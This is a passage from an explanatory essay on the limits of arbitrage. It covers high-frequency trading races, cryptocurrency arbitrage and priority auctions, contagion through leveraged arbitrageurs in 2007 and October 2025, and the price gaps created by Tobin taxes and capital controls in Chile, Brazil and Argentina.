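market maker: kh − (J − h)(N − 1)/N

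each sniper: (J − h)/N

Any firm can choose either role, so competition makes the two gains equal. That gives kh = J − h, or

h = J ÷ (k + 1)

With J at 10 cents and k at 4, h is 2 cents. The four investors pay 8 cents in total, and the firms race for the same 8 cents. This result doesn't depend on how many firms there are or how fast they are, so investors would pay the same amount if every bot became twice as fast.

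Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for an interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them at a single price. The market maker would usually have time to cancel its old offer. If it didn't, the snipers would have to outbid each other, which would push the price towards $100.10 instead of giving the profit to the fastest. A bot that is 0.1 milliseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only from news in the last 0.1 milliseconds of each interval, a thousandth of the time. Prices in two markets could stay apart for up to a tenth of a second longer, which would matter to very few people.

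In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured actual races using nine weeks of messages to the London Stock Exchange from 2015. Ordinary market data include only the winner's trade, but these messages also include orders and cancellations that arrived too late. Each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, had about one race per minute, and races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

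An average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can change). But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost about £5 for every £100,000 traded (0.005%), and that eliminating them would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. Those costs are part of the wedge, so bots that race to close price gaps can widen the no-trade band for slower traders.

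### Cents per trade on Binance and Kraken

In *A Truckload of Satoshis*, Nemmi, La Morgia and colleagues (2026) looked for a simple kind of arbitrage on two cryptocurrency exchanges. Suppose one bitcoin buys either 30 ether or 582,012 dogecoin, and each dogecoin buys 0.000052 ether. A trader who wants ether can get 30.26 for one bitcoin by buying dogecoin first, about 0.9% more than by buying ether directly. Nemmi and colleagues call this one-way arbitrage, because the trader does not convert the ether back into bitcoin.

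The exchanges publish the time, price and size of every trade, but not who made it, so Nemmi and colleagues searched for pairs of trades in which the second sold the same amount of a coin that the first had bought, to within 0.001%. On Binance they required the second trade to follow within 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, depending on the type of order. They chose these limits by checking which delays were profitable overall. The limits probably exclude many coincidences, but they also exclude slow, failed attempts, so the study may overstate the profits.

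They found 402 million likely cases on Binance between August 2017 and May 2023, accounting for just under 1% of trading volume. For one type of order, the most common delay between a bot's two trades fell from 70–80 milliseconds to under 10. This delay measures how fast the bots traded, not how long the price gap had already been open.

Total profit on Binance was 73.3 million dollars before fees and 31.2 million after the lowest published fees. The fees also help explain how large the remaining gaps were:

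| | Binance | Kraken |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap traded, spring 2023 | 0.038% | 0.204% |
| Lowest published fees for both trades | 0.036% to 0.048% | 0.08% to 0.16% |
| Average profit per case after fees, whole period | 4 to 15 cents | 36 to 68 cents |

On Binance, the gap had shrunk to about the size of the fees. Kraken charged higher fees and had larger gaps, as expected from the no-trade band, but its gaps also exceeded its fees by more. Its bots were slower and its volume much smaller, so competition was probably weaker. Both trades took place on the same exchange, so capital controls and slow transfers cannot explain these gaps.

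*Wish or reality?* (Muck, Schmidl and Wolf, 2025) used price quotes instead of completed trades, so it also captured price gaps that nobody traded on. The researchers recorded 30.9 million observations on Binance during one week in June 2024 and checked whether a trader could profit by exchanging dollars for bitcoin, bitcoin for litecoin, and litecoin for dollars. This seemed profitable 4,879 times, but 96.9% of the opportunities were too small to cover even the lowest fees. Only 18 were profitable for an ordinary customer, and they would have earned at most $17.73 in total.

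About 16% of the 4,879 gaps lasted more than five seconds, a long time for a bot that trades in milliseconds. Most of the gaps were too small to cover the fees, so even fast traders could not profit by closing them.

The edge of the band also differs between traders. At the lowest fee level, 150 opportunities were profitable instead of 18. Nemmi and colleagues found that bots kept trading heavily on Binance for nearly a year when one type of order should have lost money at the lowest published fees. They suggest that some firms had negotiated lower fees. If so, the firms with the lowest fees determine where the price gap stops shrinking, and other traders have no profitable trades left.

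### Risk falls with speed, but fees do not

Speed does reduce one part of the wedge, the risk that the price will fall before the trader can sell. If price changes are independent over time, the size of a typical move grows with the square root of the wait. For a coin with an annual volatility of 60%, it would be:

| Wait | Typical price move |
|---|---|
| 9 hours | 1.9% |
| 1 minute | 0.08% |
| 100 milliseconds | 0.003% |

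In 2017, a newspaper's transfer of bitcoin to South Korea took nine hours. Cutting that time to a minute makes many more price gaps worth trading, and cutting it further to 100 milliseconds also helps. At that point, a 0.05% fee is about 15 times the typical price move during the transfer, so more speed does almost nothing to narrow the range of gaps that are too small to trade profitably.

*Building Trust Takes Time* (2018) estimates the minimum price gap between cryptocurrency exchanges that would compensate traders for this kind of risk. Actual gaps were larger when the estimated minimum was higher. *Second Thoughts* uses prices from July to September 2025 to simulate faster execution on Ethereum, which normally adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. With execution every second, the simulated trader made 535% more arbitrage trades between Binance and Uniswap, an exchange that runs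 on the blockchain. Real traders, however, might respond to faster blocks by competing harder for the same opportunities.

Lower trading costs or risks can narrow price gaps even if arbitrage gets no faster. In 2015 Hungary's currency joined CLS, a settlement system that completes each side of a currency trade only if the other side also pays. This greatly reduced the risk of paying and receiving nothing in return. *Settlement Risk and Currency Markets* (2026) finds that price discrepancies within sets of three currencies narrowed afterward.

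### Who keeps the profit

Arbitrage trades made entirely on a blockchain are easier to study because anyone can see the trader's address. They are also safer for the arbitrageur, who can combine the purchase and sale into one transaction that either succeeds completely or has no effect. *Crypto arbitrage*, published by Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data, counted 139 million such trades on five blockchains in the year to 29 August 2026, with an average profit of 69 cents.

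On Ethereum, annual profit has fallen about 94% since 2021, while the number of bots reached a record:

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage trades per year | 2.0 million | 3.8 million (at the rate of the first eight months) |
| Bots in the busiest month | 592 | 919 |
| Average profit per trade | $320.47 | $7.74 |
| Profit as a share of the money committed | 1.74% | 0.75% |

Profit per trade fell to about a fortieth of its earlier level, but profit per dollar committed fell by only a little more than half. The rest of the decline came from the average trade shrinking from about $18,400 to $1,000. Bots were still finding gaps, but there was very little money to be made from most of them.

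Bitquery concludes that competition eliminated the profits and did not just move them elsewhere, but its data cannot settle this because they exclude trades with one half on a blockchain and the other on an ordinary exchange such as Binance. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* estimates that 19 major traders made 233.8 million dollars from these mixed trades on Ethereum between August 2023 and March 2025, and that three of them made about three-quarters of that total. That is about 148 million dollars a year, compared with Bitquery's 85.5 million for fully on-chain arbitrage on Ethereum in 2024. Some of the missing profit may well have moved to firms that could trade in both places.

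Large price gaps also persist where few people trade. On 19 December 2025, bots made 264,969 arbitrage trades on another blockchain, BNB Chain. The 100 most profitable trades earned 99.5% of the day's 7.1 million dollars and involved a token that hardly anyone else traded.

On Ethereum, arbitrage bots pay the companies that assemble blocks to put their transactions first. In Bitquery's 30-day sample, these companies received 49.3% of the bots' profit, network fees took 9.4%, and the bots' owners kept 41.3%.

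Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, sells priority directly. Since April 2025 it has held an auction for each minute. During that minute, the winner's transactions go through immediately, while everyone else's wait 200 milliseconds. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so the network earns a lot only if at least two bidders compete.

Two trading firms, Wintermute and Selini Capital, won most of the auctions until February 2026. They then began to get priority through Kairos, which buys the minute and resells access to it. *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (2026) reports that the price paid fell from 62.7% of the highest bid to 14.8%, while the traders' estimated arbitrage profits before these payments hardly changed. Arbitrum therefore received a smaller share of the value. Nobody outside the firms knows how the rest was divided, because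 the traders could pay Kairos privately. There is no direct evidence that the two traders agreed to stop bidding against each other.

Kairos also collects some transactions for about 100 milliseconds and ranks them by profitability. Within each batch, how much a trade is worth matters more than whether it arrives first, as in Budish and colleagues' auctions. But a reseller runs these batches, and it can keep what traders pay for a better place in the order.

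### Bots in the Korean bitcoin trade

A June 2026 study of 16,228 arbitrage trades between Binance and the Korean exchange Bithumb found that 96% finished within five minutes. 商傳媒's *機器人交易改變南韓比特幣市場生態* (2026) reports these figures without naming the study's authors, and takes them as strong evidence of automation.

That is likely, though a person with money ready on both exchanges could also finish in five minutes. The speed is better evidence of how the traders moved their coins. Bitcoin transfers often take longer than five minutes, so these traders probably use a faster coin or keep balances on both exchanges, buying on one while selling on the other. Traders who keep balances on both still have to move coins and money later to restore them, and Korea's restrictions apply to those transfers. A sample of completed trades also excludes every price gap that was not worth trading or that nobody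 was allowed to trade.

商傳媒 suggests that a wide premium may now reflect the bots' quick reactions more than demand from Korean investors. This seems backwards, because arbitrage narrows the gap. If a premium persists, the bots have probably run out of money, permission or profitable trades. The same goes for the record discount of summer 2026. If bots can trade within five minutes, their speed doesn't explain a gap that lasts for months.

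In February 2026, some 620,000 bitcoins accidentally appeared in the internal database of the exchange Bithumb without real coins behind them, and a wave of selling crashed the price there. The accident isolated Bithumb almost completely, because arbitrageurs could not withdraw nonexistent coins to sell abroad. According to the data company Amberdata, the price still recovered quickly because Koreans who already had accounts and Korean won at Bithumb bought the cheap bitcoin.

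## Losses passed between markets by shared arbitrageurs

Arbitrageurs who have just lost money, unlike the buyers at Bithumb, may have to sell. If they trade in several markets, they may sell in one where nothing has happened.

### One fund in two markets

Suppose a fund with $10 million in capital runs two unrelated arbitrage trades. In each, it has bought $50 million of a cheap asset and shorted the same amount of its more expensive twin. Its lenders let it hold up to ten times its capital in cheap assets, so it is already at the limit.

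The cheap asset in the first market then falls 4%, while its twin doesn't move. The fund loses $2 million, leaving it with $8 million of capital and $98 million of cheap assets. The new limit is $80 million, so it has to sell $18 million. If it divides the sales equally, it sells $9 million in the second market, which widens a price gap that the fund had been narrowing.

The sales cause further losses. If selling $9 million lowers the price of each cheap asset by 1%, the fund loses another $0.8 million on the $80 million it still holds, and must sell $7.2 million more. Each later round of sales is smaller, and the price in the second market ends up about 1.6% lower. In a thinner market, where the first sale lowered prices by 2.5%, the second round would be as large as the first.

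### Wealth and collateral

Traders can behave this way even when no lender limits them and no investors withdraw money. A 2001 model by Kyle and Xiong has two risky assets and arbitrageurs with logarithmic utility, who feel a given percentage loss equally whether they are rich or poor. Gromb and Vayanos (2002) explain in *Equilibrium and welfare in markets with financially constrained arbitrageurs* that such traders want smaller risky positions when their wealth falls. If the fund above had freely chosen to hold ten times its capital, it would want only about $80 million of assets after losing $2 million. It would sell in both markets, and the two prices would become more correlated. It might sell less than a fund with a strict limit, because lower prices make the assets more attractive.

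In Gromb and Vayanos' own model, collateral requirements constrain arbitrageurs. Two assets have identical payoffs, but most investors can trade only one of them. When investors in the first market want to sell and those in the second want to buy, arbitrageurs buy the first asset and short the second. Each market's broker accepts only cash and that market's asset as collateral, so an arbitrageur needs enough money in each account to cover the worst loss that account could suffer before the next period.

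Suppose news can move both prices by at most δ, and each price is due to move towards the other by n. An arbitrageur with capital w can then hold at most

w ÷ [2(δ − n)]

shares on each side. With capital of $10 million, δ of $2 and n of 40 cents, the maximum is 3.125 million shares. After a loss of $2 million it is 2.5 million. News that causes a loss in one account causes an equal gain in the other, but neither broker takes the other account into consideration.

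This model has only one pair of assets, though the paper mentions contagion between unrelated trades as a possible extension. *The Dynamics of Financially Constrained Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2017) models arbitrageurs who choose among many pairs and invest where they earn the most per dollar of collateral. When a loss leaves them with less capital, they demand a higher return on every trade, so price gaps widen even in pairs that the original shock did not affect. Gaps widen most where the assets are volatile or the gap will take a long time to close. The higher returns then gradually rebuild the arbitrageurs' capital.

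### Too much risk or too little

Arbitrageurs who fear that price gaps will widen may keep some capital in reserve, as in Shleifer and Vishny's model. But each one ignores the effect of its own trades on prices, which is negligible, even though their combined effect is large.

If the arbitrageurs had all taken smaller positions before a gap widened, they would have lost less and had more money to invest afterwards. The gap would then have widened less, reducing their losses further. Other investors would have faced a wider gap in calm times but would have got better prices when they most needed to trade. Gromb and Vayanos show in their 2002 paper that smaller positions can leave everyone better off.

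They also show that arbitrageurs can take too little risk. Arbitrageurs who start with almost no positions lose nothing when a gap widens, and can profit. If they all started with slightly larger positions, the gap would widen further and they would earn more from it. The extra capital would let them serve other investors better later. Again, no single arbitrageur takes this effect into account.

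Neither result always holds. In the version of the model that Gromb and Vayanos solve in full, arbitrageurs take the right amount of risk if future demand is certain or the trade lasts only a short time. They take too much risk when the trade lasts a long time and they have invested almost as much as their collateral allows. Banning arbitrage would make everyone in the model worse off. Gromb and Vayanos suggest that tightening arbitrageurs' financial constraints might sometimes be beneficial, but they call their policy conclusions speculative.

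### The quant funds in August 2007

In August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable American hedge funds lost between 5% and 30% in about two weeks. They used statistical rules to buy some shares and short others in roughly equal amounts, so that market-wide movements would hardly affect them. This strategy is often called statistical arbitrage, although no contract or conversion right ties the share prices together.

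The funds did not disclose their positions, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. With N shares, the weight on each is

−(its return yesterday − the average return yesterday) ÷ N

A share that fell 3% when the average share rose 1% gets a weight of 4% ÷ N. The strategy makes money if such moves partly reverse.

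The strategy's average daily return had dropped from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006. Khandani and Lo reasoned that funds had borrowed more to make up for this. To earn as much as in 1998, a fund would have had to buy about $4 of shares and sell another $4 short for each dollar of capital, which is leverage of 8 to 1.

| Date in 2007 | Strategy without leverage | Strategy at 8 to 1 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
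| Monday 6 August | 0.50% | 2.01% | 2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | 0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | 1.44% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 August | 5.92% | 23.67% | 0.04% |

Without leverage, the strategy lost only 0.43% over the week. With leverage of 8 to 1, it lost more than a quarter of its capital in three days. A fund that cut its positions on Thursday missed much of Friday's rebound.

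In Khandani and Lo's explanation, a firm that had lost money on mortgage-related investments sold a large portfolio of shares, because shares were easier to sell. Those sales moved prices against other funds with similar positions, which then cut their own holdings. An owner with investments in both markets is needed to carry the losses into shares, but they can then spread between funds just because those funds hold the same shares.

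The evidence for the second step is fairly strong. On Tuesday and Wednesday the stock market rose, and Khandani and Lo found nothing unusual in indices of bonds, currencies and commodities. Friday's rebound also suggests forced selling, since bad news about the companies would have had a more lasting effect. Losses were especially large on shares of medium-sized companies, which were probably the most attractive to these funds. The smallest companies' shares were too hard to trade in bulk, and the strategy earned little on the largest.

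The cause of Thursday's loss is less clear. The French bank BNP Paribas had suspended withdrawals from three mortgage-related funds, and the whole stock market fell almost 3%, so news may account for part of the loss.

The link to mortgages is the weakest part of the explanation. Khandani and Lo infer it mainly from the timing, do not identify the first seller, and repeatedly call their conclusions tentative. In a follow-up based on individual trades, Khandani and Lo (2008) found signs that funds had begun selling in July. A simulated market-making strategy lost money in the week of 6 August, which suggests that market makers began withdrawing capital around 8 August. If so, prices moved as much as they did partly because there were fewer buyers, and a smaller forced sale could have caused the same losses.

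### Cryptocurrencies on 10 October 2025

The crash of 10 October 2025 began when the US government unexpectedly announced large tariffs on Chinese imports, which affected every cryptocurrency. Exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions within 24 hours, and bitcoin fell 18% from its record high, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). Coins falling together is poor evidence of contagion through arbitrageurs here, since investors everywhere were reacting to the same announcement.

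Perpetual futures are contracts with no expiry date that let people bet on a coin's price while depositing only part of its value. When a trader's deposit runs low, the exchange liquidates the position, meaning it forces the position to close. If that leaves a shortfall, the exchange can close other traders' winning positions to cover it, which *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes as a last resort. According to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), the exchange Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way on 10 October, mostly between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) cites reports that Binance and other major exchanges did the same.

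An exchange can break up an arbitrage trade by closing a trader's winning position. Suppose a trader owns $10 million of bitcoin on one exchange and has sold $10 million of bitcoin futures on another. If bitcoin falls 15%, the trader gains $1.5 million on the futures and loses the same amount on the coins. If the second exchange then closes the futures position, the trader is left with $8.5 million of bitcoin and no protection against a further fall, and may sell the bitcoin on the first exchange. Selling can therefore spread from one exchange to another through a trader who has lost nothing overall. It is unclear how much of the selling on 10 October happened this way.

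The dollar token USDe fell much further on Binance than on other large trading venues. The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) reports that USDe fell below 66 cents there, and that two other tokens, WBETH and BNSOL, also departed from their usual values. Anyone who could buy USDe at that price and sell it elsewhere for close to a dollar would have made about 50%. But Oramas (2025) reports in *Binance Pays $283M to Users After Temporary Depeg* that Binance's systems were overloaded, which shut out market makers and hampered arbitrage between exchanges.

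The low price caused losses in other trades because Binance's customers used USDe as collateral. For example, 100,000 USDe would normally support a position that requires $80,000 of collateral. At 66 cents each, the tokens were worth only $66,000, so the exchange would have closed the position, even though they were worth far more elsewhere. Binance paid about $283 million to customers who had lost money this way on the three tokens. It also now values tokens such as WBETH at the rate at which holders can convert them, instead of at a distressed market price.

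The collapse of USDe is unlikely to have started the crash, although some people blamed the failed pegs for all of it. Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* denies that explanation because the market reached its low between 21:20 and 21:21 UTC and the severe depegging came after 21:36. Binance has an obvious interest in this account, but the times fit Hyperliquid's public records. Smaller deviations before 21:36 could still have triggered some liquidations, and the later collapse clearly added to customers' losses.

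Binance offered another explanation for the extreme falls in some smaller coins, attributing them partly to limit orders that customers had placed years earlier and never cancelled. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) calls the event a "collateral-depeg cascade", but its data cannot settle the dispute. Binance no longer publishes detailed liquidation records, so the study had to rely on indirect measures.

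### When arbitrageurs absorb shocks

The fund in the first example had to sell because it had borrowed as much as it could. If it had started with $30 million in each market, the same 4% fall would have cost it $1.2 million, leaving it with $8.8 million of capital and $58.8 million of cheap assets. Its new limit would have been $88 million, so it could have bought up to $29 million more of the asset that had fallen, and would not have had to sell anything in the second market. Even with $42 million in each market, it would not have had to sell.

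*Convergence trading with wealth effects* (2001) describes the same change in behaviour in a model with one risky asset. Arbitrageurs usually reduce volatility by trading against noise traders. After large enough losses they sell, and in extreme cases they trade in the same direction as the noise traders.

Sharing arbitrageurs among markets can also make each market steadier. Suppose ten similar markets each have their own arbitrageurs, and their price gaps typically move by 1%, for unrelated reasons. If the same arbitrageurs instead trade in all ten, each gap responds to the average of the ten shocks. The gaps then move exactly together, which looks like contagion, but the typical move is only 1% ÷ √10, or about 0.3%. This simplifies a result in Gromb and Vayanos' 2017 paper, where sharing also makes the arbitrageurs' own wealth less volatile.

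The average gap across all ten markets is no steadier than before, because independent moves would already have partly cancelled out. An earlier version of the paper, Gromb and Vayanos (2015), reaches the same conclusion for identical markets, and finds that a small market can become less stable when it shares arbitrageurs with a large one. If gaps typically move by 10% in one market and 1% in another, averaging the two shocks produces moves of about 5% in both, which halves the first market's volatility and makes the second five times as volatile.

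In *Financially constrained arbitrage and cross-market contagion* (2012), Vayanos and Gromb find that unrelated pairs of assets are most closely correlated when arbitrageurs have a moderate amount of wealth. This is probably because rich arbitrageurs can bear losses without selling, while poor ones hold too little for their sales to matter.

Most of this is theory, but studies that Gromb and Vayanos cite in the 2015 version support the idea that capital matters. Comerton-Forde and colleagues found that market makers on the New York Stock Exchange quoted wider spreads after losing money. Coval and Stafford found that shares sold by distressed mutual funds later did unusually well, which suggests that forced sales had pushed their prices too low.

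In August 1998, Russia defaulted on its bonds, and Long-Term Capital Management and other bond arbitrage funds lost heavily. Khandani and Lo's simulated share-trading strategy was barely affected, unlike in August 2007. On its worst day in August and September 1998, it lost 1.62%, and it gained 6.59% the next day. Khandani and Lo suggest that fewer firms traded both bonds and shares in 1998, that less money followed such strategies, and that the funds borrowed less. All three had changed by 2007, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

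## Taxes and conversion charges on cross-market trade

Traders who hold positions in several markets can spread losses from one to another. A government that wants to weaken these connections can charge for trades between the markets, which deliberately widens the price gap that can persist between them. The best-known such plan is a uniform tax on exchanging one currency for another. The American economist James Tobin proposed it in 1972 and again in a 1978 address, reprinted as *A Proposal for Monetary Reform* (Tobin, 2003).

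### Sand in the wheels

Tobin's complaint was that money crosses borders much faster than goods and workers do, and that exchange rates move much faster than wages and shop prices. When a central bank cuts interest rates to help a weak economy, savers can move their money abroad almost at once, so countries cannot keep interest rates that differ much from each other. Tobin wanted to slow brief trips into another currency without discouraging long-term investment. A flat tax does this because an investor pays the same amount whether the money stays abroad for a week or for ten years. With a tax of 1% in each direction, a round trip costs 2%:

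| Time abroad | Extra annual yield needed to cover the tax |
|---|---|
| One week | 104 percentage points |
| Three months | 8 points |
| One year | 2 points |
| Ten years | 0.2 points |

An investor who leaves the capital abroad permanently and brings home only the income needs an even smaller yield advantage. A foreign yield of 10.2% would roughly match 10% at home.

The tax would also fall on payments for imported goods. Tobin did not want to burden trade but saw no other way to stop people from disguising financial deals as purchases. He also expected "ingenious patterns of evasion" but argued that evasion costs money, so it too would slow the flows. Sixteen years later, *Two Cases for Sand in the Wheels of International Finance* (Eichengreen, Tobin and Wyplosz, 1994) recommended similar friction for European countries preparing to share a currency.

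Arbitrageurs also buy and sell currencies within short periods, so Tobin's tax deters someone who would buy a currency because it is too cheap just as much as someone who buys it because everyone else is buying. Whether the tax calms prices depends on which group it drives away, and Tobin's arithmetic doesn't show this.

### Charges compared with caps

The effect on prices is easier to work out for a good that crosses the boundary once. Suppose it costs 100 dollars on both sides and moving it costs 5 dollars. As with the hour of computing, the inside price follows the outside price only once the gap exceeds the charge. If the outside price rises 12%, to 112 dollars, the inside price rises to 107.

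A government could instead charge nothing for cross-market trade but cap the quantity. Suppose traders may carry 2,000 units a month, every 1,000 units they take out raises the inside price by 1%, and the outside market is too large for their trades to affect its price.

| Rise in outside price | Rise in inside price with a 5% charge | Rise in inside price in the first month with the cap |
|---|---|---|
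| 1% | 0 | 1% |
| 3% | 0 | 2% |
| 12% | 7% | 2% |
| 40% | 35% | 2% |

The charge blocks small disturbances but lets most of a large one through, while the cap lets small disturbances through and blocks most of a large one. A charge therefore protects well against everyday price movements but poorly against a crash, unless it is so high that it stops nearly all trade in normal times.

The cap protects the inside price only temporarily. If the outside price stays 12% higher, the inside price rises another 2% each month, and the two meet after six months. The charge keeps 5 percentage points of the difference out of the inside price for as long as the charge is in place.

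The charge and the cap also differ in who gets the money. The government collects the charge of 5 dollars a unit. Under the cap, whoever has permission to trade earns the price gap, which is still 10 dollars a unit at the end of the first month. This makes permission worth buying, borrowing or faking, as with the annual allowances for sending money out of South Korea.

Magud, Reinhart and Rogoff conclude from a model of controls on short-term capital flows that whether a charge and a cap have the same effect depends on the size of those flows. A cap well above the usual flow has no effect until the flow surges, while traders pay a charge every day.

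### A gap in one direction only

If leaving a market costs 5% and entering it is free, the inside price can drop to 5% below the outside price before anyone gains by carrying goods out. It cannot rise above the outside price, because traders would bring goods in at no cost. The no-trade band therefore runs from −5% to zero, rather than from −5% to 5% as it would if entry also cost 5%. Rules can have the same effect. India's barrier to creating new American receipts let those of Infosys become so expensive, but holders could still convert receipts into local shares, so the receipts could not become far cheaper than the shares.

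The direction reverses when the charge falls on money instead of the good. *Cross-border trading as a mechanism for implicit capital flight* (Auguste, Dominguez and colleagues, 2006) explains this for a company whose shares trade at home and as receipts in New York. If the government taxes money leaving the country but lets people convert shares freely, a share is a way to get money out. Residents will pay extra for it, up to the cost of the cheapest other way out, so the share costs more at home than in New York. If the government taxes money coming in, foreigners who want to invest will pay extra for a receipt they can convert, so the price is higher in New York.

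Levy Yeyati, Schmukler and Van Horen (2009), in *International financial integration through the law of one price*, found that controls on capital outflows made shares from emerging economies more expensive at home than abroad, while controls on inflows made them cheaper. Stricter controls had larger effects. Where controls did not interfere, the no-trade bands were narrow, particularly for heavily traded shares, and price gaps outside these bands closed quickly.

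The evidence from comparing countries is weaker. Auguste and colleagues took one company from each of up to 37 countries in 1999 and compared the price gap with several indices of capital controls. Countries with stricter controls tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant without Colombia and India. Most of the indices do not separate controls on inflows from controls on outflows, and an annual average can hide a gap that opens for a few weeks in a crisis.

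A small gap is also ambiguous, because it may mean either that few people want to move money or that many do and have found a cheap way around the rules. *How Effective Are Capital Controls?* by Edwards (1999) argues that controls on outflows have seldom worked as expected, while *Crises, capital controls, and financial integration* by Levy Yeyati, Schmukler and Van Horen rejects the common view that investors can easily evade controls. Both can be right, because a large price gap shows that evasion is expensive, but people who pay for it still get their money out.

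### Chile's reserve requirement

From 1991 to 1998, Chile charged for inflows without calling it a tax. Anyone who brought in certain kinds of foreign money had to leave part of it with the central bank, without interest. For most of the period the share was 30% and the deposit lasted a year, however long the rest of the money stayed. If u is the share deposited and i the annual interest rate, the cost of each dollar the investor could actually use was

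i × u ÷ (1 − u)

With i at 5% and u at 30%, this is 2.1 cents. Spread over the length of the investment, that is 8.6% a year for a three-month investment, 2.1% for a one-year investment and 0.4% for a five-year investment. These rates are close to Tobin's schedule.

By that calculation, Chilean interest rates for short loans could have stayed several points above foreign ones, but the measured effect was much smaller. The gap in interest rates widened after the requirement began, but De Gregorio, Valdés and Edwards found no significant long-run effect on the gap or on the real exchange rate. The clearest change was a shift in inflows towards longer maturities, which Tobin had hoped a tax would produce.

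*The Effect of Capital Controls on Interest Rate Differentials* by Herrera and Valdés (1999) offers a reason for the small effect on interest rates. In its model, investors face costs of entering and leaving Chile and uncertainty about future rates, so they move large sums only when the interest gap passes an upper or lower limit. With numbers estimated for Chile, the controls could sustain a much smaller gap than the simple calculation implies. An investor who has paid to enter can lend again in Chile when a three-month loan ends, spreading the same 2.1 cents over several years.

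Edwards and Rigobon found that tighter controls made Chile's exchange rate less sensitive to external events but more volatile overall. The controls also kept out foreigners who might have bought when Chileans were selling. This could explain the higher volatility, although the result alone doesn't establish that it did.

In 1995 Chile extended the requirement to Chilean shares traded in New York, which investors could previously use to avoid it. Rabinovitch, Silva and Susmel (2003), in *Returns on ADRs and Arbitrage in Emerging Markets*, compared 14 Chilean companies with six from Argentina, which had no such controls between 1993 and late 2001. They estimated how far a share's daily returns at home and in New York had to diverge before arbitrage began. This threshold averaged about 1.2 percentage points in Argentina and 1.7 in Chile. When the difference exceeded the threshold, about 45%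 of it disappeared the next day in Argentina and 34% in Chile.

Delay was one of the barriers to arbitrage in Chile. An arbitrageur who sold converted shares in Santiago needed the central bank's permission to exchange the pesos for dollars and send them abroad, and for most of the period the bank could take up to seven days to decide. But when Chile dismantled its controls, the threshold rose from 1.64 to 1.93 points. Trading had thinned in both Chile and Argentina, and Rabinovitch and colleagues found that the difference between the two countries was no longer significant once they accounted for trading activity. The controls may have mattered less to arbitrageurs than the shortage of people to trade with.

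### Brazil's tax on portfolio inflows

In October 2009 Brazil put a 2% tax on money that foreigners brought in to buy shares or bonds. Foreigners could avoid it by buying newly created American receipts in New York. A month later the government taxed the creation of receipts at 1.5%. From then on, creating receipts was profitable only when their price exceeded that of the shares by more than about 1.5% plus ordinary trading costs.

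Foreigners especially wanted Brazilian bonds because of their high interest rates, and within a year the government raised the tax on them to 6%. That tax is equivalent to 24 percentage points of annual yield on a bond held for three months, and 1.2 points on one held for five years. Brazil dropped the tax on share purchases in December 2011 and on bonds in June 2013. The economists Marcos Chamon and Márcio Garcia later concluded that the measures had partly separated Brazilian markets from foreign ones, citing the premium on American receipts among their evidence.

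### Argentina's frozen deposits

Argentina's controls of 2001 were closer to a ban than a charge, and they produced much larger price gaps. Depositors withdrew more than 15 billion dollars from Argentine banks between July and November. On 3 December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week and in effect stopped people from sending money abroad. Argentines called this the Corralito, or playpen.

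Savers could still spend their frozen deposits on shares in Buenos Aires. If a company had American receipts, they could legally convert its shares, sell the receipts in New York and keep the dollars there. Auguste and colleagues tracked 11 such companies and measured

discount = 1 − (receipt price ÷ local share price)

with both prices in dollars at the official exchange rate. The average discount was almost exactly zero before the Corralito. It was 17.9% from 3 December until 10 January 2002, the eve of the peso's devaluation, and 4.7% from then until the end of May. For the energy company Perez Companc, the stock that savers used most, it peaked at 53.1%. At that discount, a saver gave up 2.13 pesos of bank deposits for each dollar in New York, although the official rate was one to one.

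Brokerage, conversion and a new American bank account cost about 1.9% in total, too little to explain the price gap. A foreigner could have bought the cheaper receipts in New York, converted them to shares and sold those in Buenos Aires, but the pesos from the sale would have ended up in a frozen account. As with the won in South Korea, traders could not move the money even though they could move the asset.

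The freeze hardly affected prices in New York. In the week after it, the 11 companies' shares rose by an average of 13.9% in Buenos Aires, while their receipts fell by 1.3% in New York. Shares of companies without receipts rose by 9.4%, because buying any share was a way to get money out of a bank that might fail. The 4.5-point difference is a rough measure of how much more savers would pay that week for a share they could also take abroad.

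Auguste and colleagues also divide Perez Companc's peak discount, which was 54.7% including fees, into parts. They subtract 9% for the difference in value between cash and frozen deposits and 40% for the expected devaluation, which leaves 5.7% as the cost of avoiding the controls. This probably understates the cost, because when the official rate went from 1 to 1.40 pesos per dollar, the dollar rose 40% against the peso, but the peso lost only 28.6% of its value in dollars. Subtracting 28.6% instead of 40% leaves about 17%. The result also depends on how large a devaluation savers expected, and press forecasts and currency contracts implied different figures.

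Cross-listed shares went from about 40% of trading in Buenos Aires to over 80%. *Cross-Border Trading as a Mechanism for Capital Flight*, an earlier version of the study by Auguste, Dominguez and colleagues, estimates that between 835 million and 3.4 billion dollars left the country this way. The limit on withdrawals initially applied to each account, so savers also tried the simpler method of opening more accounts. According to the press, they opened some 500,000 in two days before the government changed the rule to limit withdrawals per person.

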